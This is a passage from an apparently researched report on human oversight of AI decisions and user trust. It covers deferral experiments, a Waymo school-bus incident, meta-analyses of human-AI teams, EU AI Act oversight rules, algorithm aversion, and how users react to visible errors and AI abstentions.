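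The researchers chose the photographs so that exactly half of the model's guesses were right. If the two effects stayed the same size, showing the guess would help once the model was right on more than 63 percent of the deferred cases (8.7 / 13.8). This model was right on 57.7 percent of all the photographs it deferred on, so hiding the guess would still be better, but only narrowly. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the result to hold for every task. Two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better when they knew about the deferral, but the guess affected them somewhat differently.

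In the study of respiratory failure, clinicians were less accurate when the AI hid its wrong scores than when they worked alone. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, used a version that withheld those scores and displayed a message that the model was deferring to them. It still showed its scores for the patient's other possible causes. Accuracy on the withheld conditions was 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for clinicians who saw the wrong scores and 62 percent for clinicians working alone. Unneeded treatments returned to the unaided level of 41 percent, but missed treatments were at 42 percent, compared with 31 percent for clinicians working alone.

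Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians read the missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the causes with visible scores came to mind more easily. All of these clinicians had to confirm before continuing that a deferral expressed no opinion about the patient, but this evidently wasn't enough. The withholding step was also far better than a real one would be, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to identify which scores were wrong.

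Bondi's volunteers answered a single yes-or-no question and saw no machine opinion when the AI deferred. The clinicians got an incomplete list, which is closer to what a reviewer sees when a chatbot flags one sentence of a long answer. The clinicians' result also matters for studies like the tests of CoDoC, the deferral system for medical scans. Those tests used old readings, so they had to assume that clinicians decide an escalated case as they would have without AI. In the clinician study, that assumption would have understated missed treatments by 11 percentage points.

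### A right question and a wrong answer

According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped on the morning of January 12, 2026, for a school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

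By the standards of the earlier sections, the escalation was well designed. The car had detected a situation that called for help, the question was short and factual, and waiting was safe because the car was already stopped. The car was acting correctly until the human agent's wrong answer led it to violate Texas law. The board has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account gives no reason for the agent's mistake.

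One possible safeguard is for the car to require a second agent to confirm a "no", since a wrong "no" could kill a child, while a wrong "yes" only makes the car wait a few seconds. If each agent were wrong 5 percent of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in one case in 400. In practice, both might make the same mistake because they are looking at the same poor video, so the gain would be smaller.

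Both the remote agents and the cars' own software are suspected weaknesses. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator opened the inquiry in November 2026. The regulator is examining whether a software update fixed a defect that could make cars pass school buses after slowing or stopping. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update.

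### Human and machine together, on average

It takes many experiments, rather than single failures, to show whether adding a person usually helps. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring, it used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

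On average across the experiments, people and AI working together did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but somewhat worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (*g* = −0.23).

The average combines two opposite results. The combination of people and AI beat either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One experiment in the collection found both patterns with the same screen design and the same kind of participants. The AI was right 73 percent of the time on both of its tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time and the combination 69 percent. At identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time and the combination 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI,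 which is discouraging for reviewers of AI systems that already outperform them.

People and AI working together also did worse on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Reviewing a flagged output is usually a choice among fixed options: approve it, reject it or change it.

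Later evidence doesn't overturn the result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappears when only the experiments from 2022 and 2023 are counted. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same group's automated update of the meta-analysis, found the same pattern with generative AI included. Human-AI combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 1,955 results) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35, from the 171 results that also measured AI alone).

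These experiments are only indirect evidence about escalation. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision after getting the AI's input, rather than receiving a selected set of hard cases. Only three experiments divided the work between human and machine in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than either party alone (*g* = 0.22), but with four results the gain could easily be chance. An average score also gives little weight to a reviewer who adds nothing on most days but prevents a disaster once a year. Where the law or ethics rules out letting a machine decide alone, the relevant comparison is with people alone, and the combinations did well by that measure.

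### When reviewers share the machine's bias

Reviewers are there to prevent discrimination as well as protect accuracy. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether people correct a discriminatory AI system. The study involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

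The researchers had 528 people do sums for five minutes and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. They then trained AI models to predict the results from personal details, which included gender and nationality for the "generic" model but not for the "fair" one. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with recommendations from one of the models, and earned money if a chosen applicant did well. Those who got recommendations knew which kind of model made them.

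Professionals in a study by Gaudeul and colleagues were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. They earned no more than professionals without AI, though most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

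Reviewers who mostly ignored the AI's advice were still influenced by its bias. Without AI, the professionals slightly favored women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI, which strongly favored men, they discriminated against women. The generic AI also made them less favorable toward Italian applicants. Their own preferences still affected their decisions, and the fair AI did not remove their nationality bias. A reviewer can therefore be too skeptical to benefit from good advice and still be swayed by bad advice.

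The pay scheme may explain part of this, since it rewarded picking strong performers but not fairness. Many jobs have similar incentives, though. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on how their decisions turned out, neither of which the experiment had given them.

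### Remedies and the evidence for them

Planted test cases address reviewers' tendency to miss rare faults. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers missed rare targets because they had become too ready to answer "nothing there", not because they had lost the ability to see them. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback worked, and the benefit lasted when targets became rare again.

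A flagging system can do something similar by mixing drafts with known errors into the queue and telling reviewers immediately whether they caught them. In the million-output example, raising the share of bad cases in the queue from 8.3 to 20 percent would take about 1,600 planted drafts, which would add 133 hours of review to the original 908. Planted drafts also measure *k* directly. If a reviewer misses 30 of 100, the true miss rate is probably between 21 and 40 percent. The method works only if the planted drafts look like real ones, and the system must keep them from reaching parents.

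The evidence for limiting reviewers' workload is less direct. Mackworth's results support short shifts, as does the decline in radiologists' accuracy over a morning, which Mou and colleagues cite. Ancker's results suggest that the number of patients per day matters less than the number of alerts per patient, so removing repeated alerts might do more good than scheduling fewer appointments. A drawback of limiting workload is that the system has to deliver or abstain on the cases reviewers no longer handle.

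The most direct way to counter automation bias is to ask reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people stop and think. Together, the three designs reduced people's acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with showing only suggestions and explanations, though people liked the most effective designs least.

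But recording a judgment before seeing the AI's can also make reviewers less willing to change their minds. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who wrote down a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording a judgment first therefore suits an escalation queue, where the AI can be expected to be wrong often, better than cases where it is usually right.

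Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence is a popular remedy with little support. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

Training looks more promising, though the evidence is weak. Among the clinicians who faced a deferring AI, the 78 in the study who had used a decision support tool before did about as well as when unaided. Their rate of missed treatments was only 2 percentage points higher than when unaided, compared with 13 points higher for the 181 who hadn't used one. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

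Reviewers need time and authority, but having both doesn't ensure that they review well. The professionals in the hiring experiment had time but no clear mandate to put fairness above their employer's interests. The operator of the car that killed Elaine Herzberg had the authority to brake and probably the time, but wasn't watching the road.

### What the law asks of overseers

Governments often treat a human reviewer as sufficient protection. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms in government and found two flaws. People are generally unable to do what the policies ask of them, and the requirement makes faulty algorithms look acceptable, which lets agencies and vendors escape blame for the harm these algorithms cause. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, still describes a human in the loop as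 the default safeguard in American public-sector policy.

Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, requiring them to justify an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before using the algorithm. The public would then review and approve the plan. Walter (2023) similarly argues for using human overseers only where they are proven to prevent harm in the case at hand. The meta-analysis partly supports this view. Reviewers can add a great deal, as with the birds, but a designer can't assume they will without measuring their effect.

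The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach in Article 14, which covers "high-risk" systems such as those for hiring and lending. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
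- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it safely

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities.

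The AI Act's duty on automation bias is modest. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, and they examine how unevenly it divides responsibility for the bias between the companies that build a system and those that use it. The clinicians' experience suggests that awareness is a weak defense, since they had confirmed in writing that a deferral meant nothing and still missed more treatments. The article of the Act that imposes this duty also sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch.

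Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The original Act set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the article will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, it will apply from August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

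## How visible errors change users' trust

While professional reviewers see the cases a system escalates, users see everything it delivers and learn how reliable it is mainly from the mistakes they notice. To study how these mistakes affect trust, some researchers ask people how much they trust a system, and others offer people a choice with money at stake and record what they do. The two measures sometimes give different results.

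### Abandoning a better forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies with about 2,400 people to test whether people would keep using a statistical model after watching it make mistakes. In the first study, 361 people predicted how well business school students had done, using admissions records such as test scores and interview ratings. A model made predictions from the same records. Before the paid round, some participants watched the model make 15 predictions, some made 15 themselves, some did both and some did neither. All but the last group saw the right answer each time. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. The bonus was a dollar for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

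The model predicted more accurately than people in every study. People's average error was 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in the task about students, and 90 to 97 percent larger in a second task, ranking American states by airline passengers. But people who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Of those who saw both sets of predictions, 83 percent saw the model outperform the human, and even this group chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform. In the smaller of the two airline experiments, this last difference could have been due to chance. Watching the human forecaster make larger mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

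People's stated confidence in the first study, on a scale from 1 to 5, shows the same asymmetry:

| | Saw neither | Saw own predictions | Saw model's predictions | Saw both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the model | 3.04 | 3.17 | 2.49 | 2.63 |
| Confidence in themselves | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.60 | 2.66 |

Some loss of confidence was reasonable, since the model's predictions were off by about 23 percentiles on average. But switching to a human forecaster was a mistake, because the human's predictions were off by about 27. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 with the model and $1.38 with their own predictions.

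The ratings also understate the aversion. After watching the model, people rated their confidence in it and in the human about equally, but most of them bet on the human.

### Preferring the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them revise the guess. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound off the truth. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm and the others that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply averaged other people's guesses. The measure was the weight each person gave to the advice:

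*(final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)*

On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it, participants gave an average weight of 0.45 to advice from an algorithm and 0.30 to advice from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would therefore move to 152 if the advice came from the algorithm, but only to 149 if it came from people. Participants also relied more on the algorithm when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. Other researchers, asked by Logg and colleagues to predict the result of the attraction experiment, expected participants to be averse to the algorithm.

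The main difference is whether people had seen the algorithm fail. The participants who guessed weights hadn't, and neither had Dietvorst's control groups. Logg and colleagues point out that those control groups also chose the model more often than the human. People seem to start out favoring the algorithm and lose that preference when they see its errors.

People discount almost anyone's advice in favor of their own opinion, so an experiment will find more aversion to an algorithm when the alternative is the participant's own judgment than when it is a stranger's. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. It also weakened among national security professionals who make forecasts for a living, and ignoring the advice made them less accurate. But people's preference for their own opinion can't fully explain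 the aversion, because Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing the model err also made people more likely to choose a stranger's forecasts over the model's.

The task also matters. Jackson Lu and colleagues argue that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for a personal approach (MIT, *How we really judge AI*). MIT Sloan reports that this fits the results of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. The ibuprofen question is hard to classify, because the arithmetic has a right answer but a parent may want to ask someone who knows the child. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from two decades of consumer research and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that this aversion varies with context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers set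 up their studies.

### What people will pay for a tool that makes mistakes

Chatbots fail in stranger ways than statistical forecasts do. A chatbot may summarize a long report well and then miscount the letters in a word. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether more users abandon a tool after errors on easy tasks than after errors on hard ones in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*.

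The 577 participants, all American adults, first watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written prompts. The diagrams ranged from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork or similar complication. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, and the failures were all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. To keep participants attentive, the researchers paid them 10 cents for each correct guess about whether the tool would succeed.

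Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, writing their own prompts and earning 50 cents for each success. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and participants who bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Their bids did not affect the price, so they gained nothing by bidding more or less than the chance was worth to them. Because a poor bid could cost them money, the bids serve as a measure of reliance.

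| Failures in ten demonstrations | Average bid | Value if the tool kept the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column is the success rate multiplied by 50 cents. More errors reduced the bids, and both decreases were statistically significant. But the bids fell by only 6 cents between the top row and the bottom one, while the value of the tool fell by 20. Participants had good reason to bid below the last column, because their own prompts might be worse than the ones in the demonstrations. Even if they expected only 60 percent as many successes, though, their bids should have fallen from 27 cents to 15, which is twice the actual drop.

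The average bid was $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. The gap was about 2 cents among people who saw one failure and 1 cent among those who saw several, although Anthis and colleagues had expected repeated failures to widen it. They had reasoned that a tool is harder to predict when it fails where a person would succeed, and that people pay less for something unpredictable.

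Anthis and colleagues explain the missing effect by distinguishing whether a tool's failures match what the user expected from how clearly the user can see where it fails, though the two usually go together. People use a calculator without hesitation because they know what it can and can't do, even though it is nothing like a person. In the experiment, "it fails on the simple ones" was as easy to spot as "it fails on the complex ones". Errors scattered at random might harm trust more, and they propose testing that next.

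The experiment could detect a difference of about 5 cents, so the null result doesn't rule out a smaller one. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI did bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones. Among participants overall, stated expectations of AI fell significantly more after easy failures than after hard ones, even though bids did not. A company that surveyed its users after an embarrassing error might therefore overestimate how many it had lost.

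### Slow updating, and carryover between tasks

People also use the same chatbot for different tasks, so someone who has watched it fix their grammar may next ask it about medicine. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated assistant for three tasks in random order, with ten questions per task. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30 percent for grammar, 60 percent for travel planning and 90 percent for questions about pictures. On each question, participants either let the AI answer or answered themselves, then saw the right answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

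People carried some of their belief in the AI from one task to the next. Each additional 10 points of belief at the end of one task went with a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next. Two users whose beliefs differed by 60 points after the first task would still differ by about 18 to 26 points at the start of the second. A parent's trust in the dose chatbot may therefore depend partly on how well it helped with a cover letter earlier.

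Within each task, people changed their minds too slowly. The benchmark was Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. In this setting it says that the belief should change by

*(outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t)*

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *t* is the number of answers seen so far, and *n₀* expresses the strength of the person's starting belief as a number of earlier answers. If a user starts at 80 percent with an *n₀* of 9 and the first answer is wrong, the belief should change by (0 − 0.8) / 10, falling to 72 percent. Participants changed their beliefs by about half the amount given by the formula, which would leave this user at about 76 percent.

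Biswas and colleagues estimated *n₀* separately for each participant by asking in advance how one right or one wrong answer would change their mind. So the participants were slow to change their minds even by a standard based on their own predictions.

People handed more questions to the AI when they thought it was more likely to be right, and fewer when they felt more confident in themselves. Once the researchers accounted for these stated beliefs, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task had no separate effect on how much people delegated at the start of the next.

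People can update their beliefs slowly and still drop a forecaster after watching it for 15 rounds, because a small change in belief can reverse a choice between close alternatives. In Dietvorst's first study, people who had seen neither forecaster rated the model only 0.34 points above themselves. Watching the model lowered confidence in it by about half a point, enough to erase the lead. Users might stay with a chatbot that has no close rival even after far worse mistakes.

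### One serious mistake

Users react differently to minor and major errors, a difference that an overall error rate doesn't capture. In *Building Trust in AI*, a University at Buffalo study, Gonzalez, Amo and Das Smith (2025) had people read workplace scenarios about an AI system. The system was described either as highly competent or in neutral terms, and it made no errors, minor errors or major errors. More than 300 working adults took part, according to the university's own account, *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025). They tended to forgive minor errors, especially when the AI had a reputation for competence. Trust fell sharply after a major error, and a good reputation didn't reduce the loss.

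This is evidence about what people say they would do. The participants imagined using the AI and had nothing to lose, so they could easily say they would never trust such a system again.

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) also measured stated trust, but its participants watched a classifier label images. The study bears directly on flagging because every error was a harmless image flagged as dangerous. Each of the 364 participants played a military operator or a social media moderator and saw 14 images, with one error or none. Average trust on a 5-point scale was 3.03 for those assigned to serious errors and 3.27 for those assigned to mild ones.

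The timing of an error also mattered. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came on the last image, compared with 3.35 when a mild one did. Participants in both cases had seen 13 correct classifications. One wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The drop was clear only in the military scenario, and the combined effect of severity and timing was no longer statistically significant when Freel and colleagues excluded people who saw no errors. An error on the last image also leaves no chance for trust to recover, whereas real users may see many good answers afterwards.

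The two studies suggest that designers can't reliably predict what users will say about a system from the number of errors it makes. A chatbot that recommends drug doses could misspell drug names every day without hurting its reputation, but lose that reputation after one report of a poisoned child. Neither study shows whether people would stop using the chatbot.

### Accepting answers that are wrong

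In the experiments described so far, people learned that the AI had failed. In ordinary use they often don't, and the risk is that they trust it too much. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this risk in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which covers five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

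Some participants also had access to an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about, so the model had learned little about them and nearly always gave a wrong answer. The usual excuse for following AI, that its advice is normally good, therefore did not apply. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

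The table gives the share of questions on which people declined to answer:

| Experiment | Money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, live answers | No | 36% | 6% |
| AI on request, recorded answers | No | 44% | 3% |
| Same, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| Same, with reminders of the stakes | No | 32% | 2% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
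| | Yes | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people got 27.5 percent of the questions right without AI and 9.2 percent with it. The group with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some right answers with wrong ones, as well as leading people to answer questions they would otherwise have left blank. People were also more confident with AI, averaging 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 29.6 without it.

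Having money at stake helped a little. In the experiment with reminders, it reduced the number of questions on which people asked for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and raised the share they got right from 11 to 16 percent. But people with money at stake were still far worse off with AI than without it. In the last experiment, those shown an AI answer got 14 percent of questions right, declined to answer 7 percent and got about 79 percent wrong, losing an average of 6.5 cents per question. Those without AI lost less than a cent per question.

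These figures describe behavior in an extreme case. Marcoccia and colleagues don't know whether people would give up "I don't know" as readily if the AI were usually right, though doing so would then cause less harm. The stakes were small, and all the questions were about films, where a wrong answer hardly matters. A parent might be more careful about a child's medicine dose. But some participants saw the AI's answer without asking for it, as people using a search engine may see an AI summary above the results. The clinicians in the respiratory failure study also followed wrong scores, even though they were making treatment decisions in their own field.

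Seeing the AI fail may not be enough to correct users' overconfidence. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments in which Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied an AI's accuracy. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, even after errors. Neither payment nor time pressure eliminated this pattern.

### Errors that users don't see

A higher rate of visible errors predicts less reliance, but not how much less, because that also depends on the user's alternatives, how bad the worst mistake was and what the user believed beforehand. In the two experiments where people's reactions can be compared with what the evidence justified, the diagram bids and the assistant with three tasks, people reacted too little.

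The film questions show how people who might abandon a flawed forecaster can follow a far worse adviser when its errors are hard to see. Dietvorst's participants saw the right answer after each prediction. But few people remember what vehicle a character drove in an Italian comedy, so a wrong answer to that question looks much like a right one.

An error that the user doesn't notice also does more than fail to lower trust. It counts as a success. In the Bayesian example, a wrong answer that the user recognizes should lower the belief from 80 to 72 percent. If the user takes it for a right answer, the same formula raises the belief to 82. With enough experience, a user who notices a share *d* of the errors of a system with error rate *e* will come to believe that its accuracy is

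*1 − d × e*

when it is really *1 − e*. If a chatbot is wrong 10 percent of the time and its users notice one error in five, it will seem 98 percent accurate. More use makes the user surer of the wrong figure.

Errors in medicine doses can be hard to notice. If a chatbot recommends double the correct dose of ibuprofen for a toddler and the child shows no symptoms, the parent has no reason to doubt the advice. Coding errors are easier to notice when they crash the program, but a program with a security hole may run normally.

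Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which four are obviously wrong and six are wrong in ways that users can't detect. A checking step that blocks the four obvious errors makes the system safer, reducing wrong answers from 10 in 100 to 6 in 96. But it also removes every error from which users could have learned to be careful, so the system now appears never to fail. No experiment described here compared visible and hidden errors in the same system, so this is an inference from how people learn about accuracy when they get feedback. If it is right, a designer who improves the checking step also has to give users some other sign of which answers to doubt, such as a warning or a refusal to answer.

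## How declining to answer changes users' trust

Users can't miss an abstention the way they can miss a wrong answer, and they will react to it whether or not the withheld answer was wrong. They may also have more trust in the answers they do get, since a system that sometimes declines to answer might have good grounds for the answers it gives. Experiments clearly show that abstentions annoy users, but they haven't shown that users find the remaining answers more credible.

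### Less satisfying than a false answer

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 American adults rate an AI system's replies to 18 everyday questions, such as whether to wash chicken before cooking it. The researchers had prepared a correct answer, a believable false answer and an abstention for each question. Participants learned only at the end that some answers were false.

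One group saw nine correct answers and nine false ones. In two other groups, the AI declined to answer two questions, and in another two, it declined to answer four. The remaining answers were split evenly between correct and false. In each pair, one group saw only "I'm unable to answer that question", while the other also saw a reason, either that the AI had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. The table gives average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

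| Abstentions in 18 replies | Correct answers | False answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 2.97 | n/a |
| 2, no reason given | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| 2, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| 4, no reason given | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| 4, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

People could partly tell false answers from correct ones. On another five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of false answers at 3.05 to 3.16 and of correct answers at 3.86 to 3.98. They still rated false answers at least one point more satisfying than abstentions in every group.

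Giving a reason helped when abstentions were rare, but when they were frequent, the improvement was small and could have been due to chance. Even when abstentions were rare and explained, they lowered average satisfaction across all 18 replies from 3.38 to 3.21.

Abstaining didn't make the system's other answers more believable. Participants rated correct answers at 3.98 for accuracy when the system never abstained and between 3.86 and 3.92 when it did, and these differences were not significant. The researchers didn't target abstentions at questions the AI was likely to get wrong, so half of the delivered answers were false in every group, and participants had no reason to trust them more when the system abstained. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether users would notice the better answers delivered by a system that abstained on the right questions.

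At the end, participants rated the system as a whole on 13 items, including whether it was trustworthy and reliable. Systems that abstained scored 0.09 points lower than the one that never did, which was not a significant difference. People can evidently dislike an abstention without thinking much less of the system, at least after 15 minutes with nothing at stake.

People who strongly prefer definite answers to uncertainty did mind when a system abstained. Nahar and colleagues measured this preference before the test, and those well above average on it rated the system that never abstained 0.41 points higher than the others. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones, so false answers may be most likely to mislead the people who most want an answer.

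### Whether people still follow the advice

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) measured what people do with the next piece of advice, which satisfaction ratings don't show. Participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose one, saw the AI's reply and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

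The AI advised one group on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and these participants saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers picked those two at random, and all the advice either group received was sound, so better advice can't explain any difference between the groups.

On the last two decisions, the AI advised every participant. It always recommended a good option they hadn't chosen, so accepting the advice meant changing their choice. The table covers the 455 people in the final analysis. "Experts" are the 115 who rated their own financial skills highest.

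| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who accepted the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others who accepted the advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Experts' mental effort (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Others' mental effort (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Users who considered themselves experts responded to abstention significantly differently from those who didn't, though the drop in trust among self-rated non-experts could be due to chance. Users' actual accuracy on the decisions didn't predict how they responded.

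Abstaining seems to have kept experts from losing interest in the adviser's advice. When experts' first choice was wrong, those whose adviser always gave advice accepted its correction 57 percent of the time early on and 41 percent later. Those whose adviser sometimes abstained accepted its correction 61 percent of the time before the first abstention and 67 percent after it. This comparison includes only 182 decisions, and the decline in the first group was just short of statistical significance.

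Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort. Confident people get tired of weighing every recommendation against their own view, so they welcome a rest from it. People who feel lost get no such relief, because without advice they have to solve the problem alone. The effort ratings in the table fit this account.

But abstention's estimated effect on experts' acceptance through effort was only 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of 15.1. Participants also rated their effort after the last decision, so those who had just gone along with the AI may have remembered the task as easier. The statistical model assumes that the part of abstention's effect not explained by effort is the same for experts and other users. It estimates this part as near zero, but abstention could have raised acceptance among experts and lowered it among the others, with the two effects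 canceling out. Wolczynski and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their explanation rather than proof of it.

Experts in the comparison group may also have grown tired of needless contradiction. In cases where the other group got no advice, they got a recommendation to switch to the alternative good option, even if their first choice was already good. The researchers found that experts who had met more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later, though this check covered only some of the 115.

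Abstention also didn't significantly raise experts' stated confidence in the AI's recommendations, even though they relied on the AI more. A survey of trust would have missed this effect. The greater reliance was harmless here because the advice was always sound, but if the AI had made mistakes, the same experts could have made more mistakes by relying on it more.

### Professionals who welcomed "I don't know"

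People who have to defend what they write may react differently when an AI declines to answer. Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from AVA*, studied AVA, an AI research assistant that answers questions from a library of World Bank reports and cites the page for each claim. When the reports don't support an answer, AVA says it doesn't know, gives a short reason and suggests other ways to ask. The researchers interviewed 20 users, including lecturers, policy analysts and charity staff.

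Most of the users welcomed AVA's abstentions, and several contrasted it with chatbots that answer even when unsure. One researcher called "I don't know" half the answer, because a gap in the reports can point to a gap in the research. Others took an abstention as a cue to rephrase the question.

A few disagreed. Two saw the abstentions as a limitation of the tool rather than caution, and one of them warned that if AVA kept abstaining, "I'm just going to go and use Google."

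Different stakes may explain the contrast with Nahar's participants. A policy analyst who repeats a false figure in a meeting faces consequences, while someone rating answers about washing chicken does not. No study here tested that explanation, and the interviews are a favorable sample. The interviewees had volunteered, many already trusted the World Bank's reports, and four of the six authors work for the World Bank.

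The interviews also can't show how often users will tolerate an abstention. When AVA's library held about 50 reports, it abstained on 40 to 70 percent of questions. After the library grew to more than 4,000 reports in July 2025, the rate fell below 10 percent. Karnatak and colleagues thus reduced abstentions by adding reports, which is safer than raising the threshold for flagging doubtful answers.

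### Explaining, softening and hedging

The wording of an abstention affects how people react to it. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work in which bare denials frustrated people more than replies that gave information or redirected them. But in their own results, even the best-received abstentions scored a point below false answers.

An honest explanation is also harder to produce in a real system than in the experiment, where the researchers assigned the two reasons themselves. Such a system would have to report why it abstained, which can't be determined from a doubt score of 0.3 alone.

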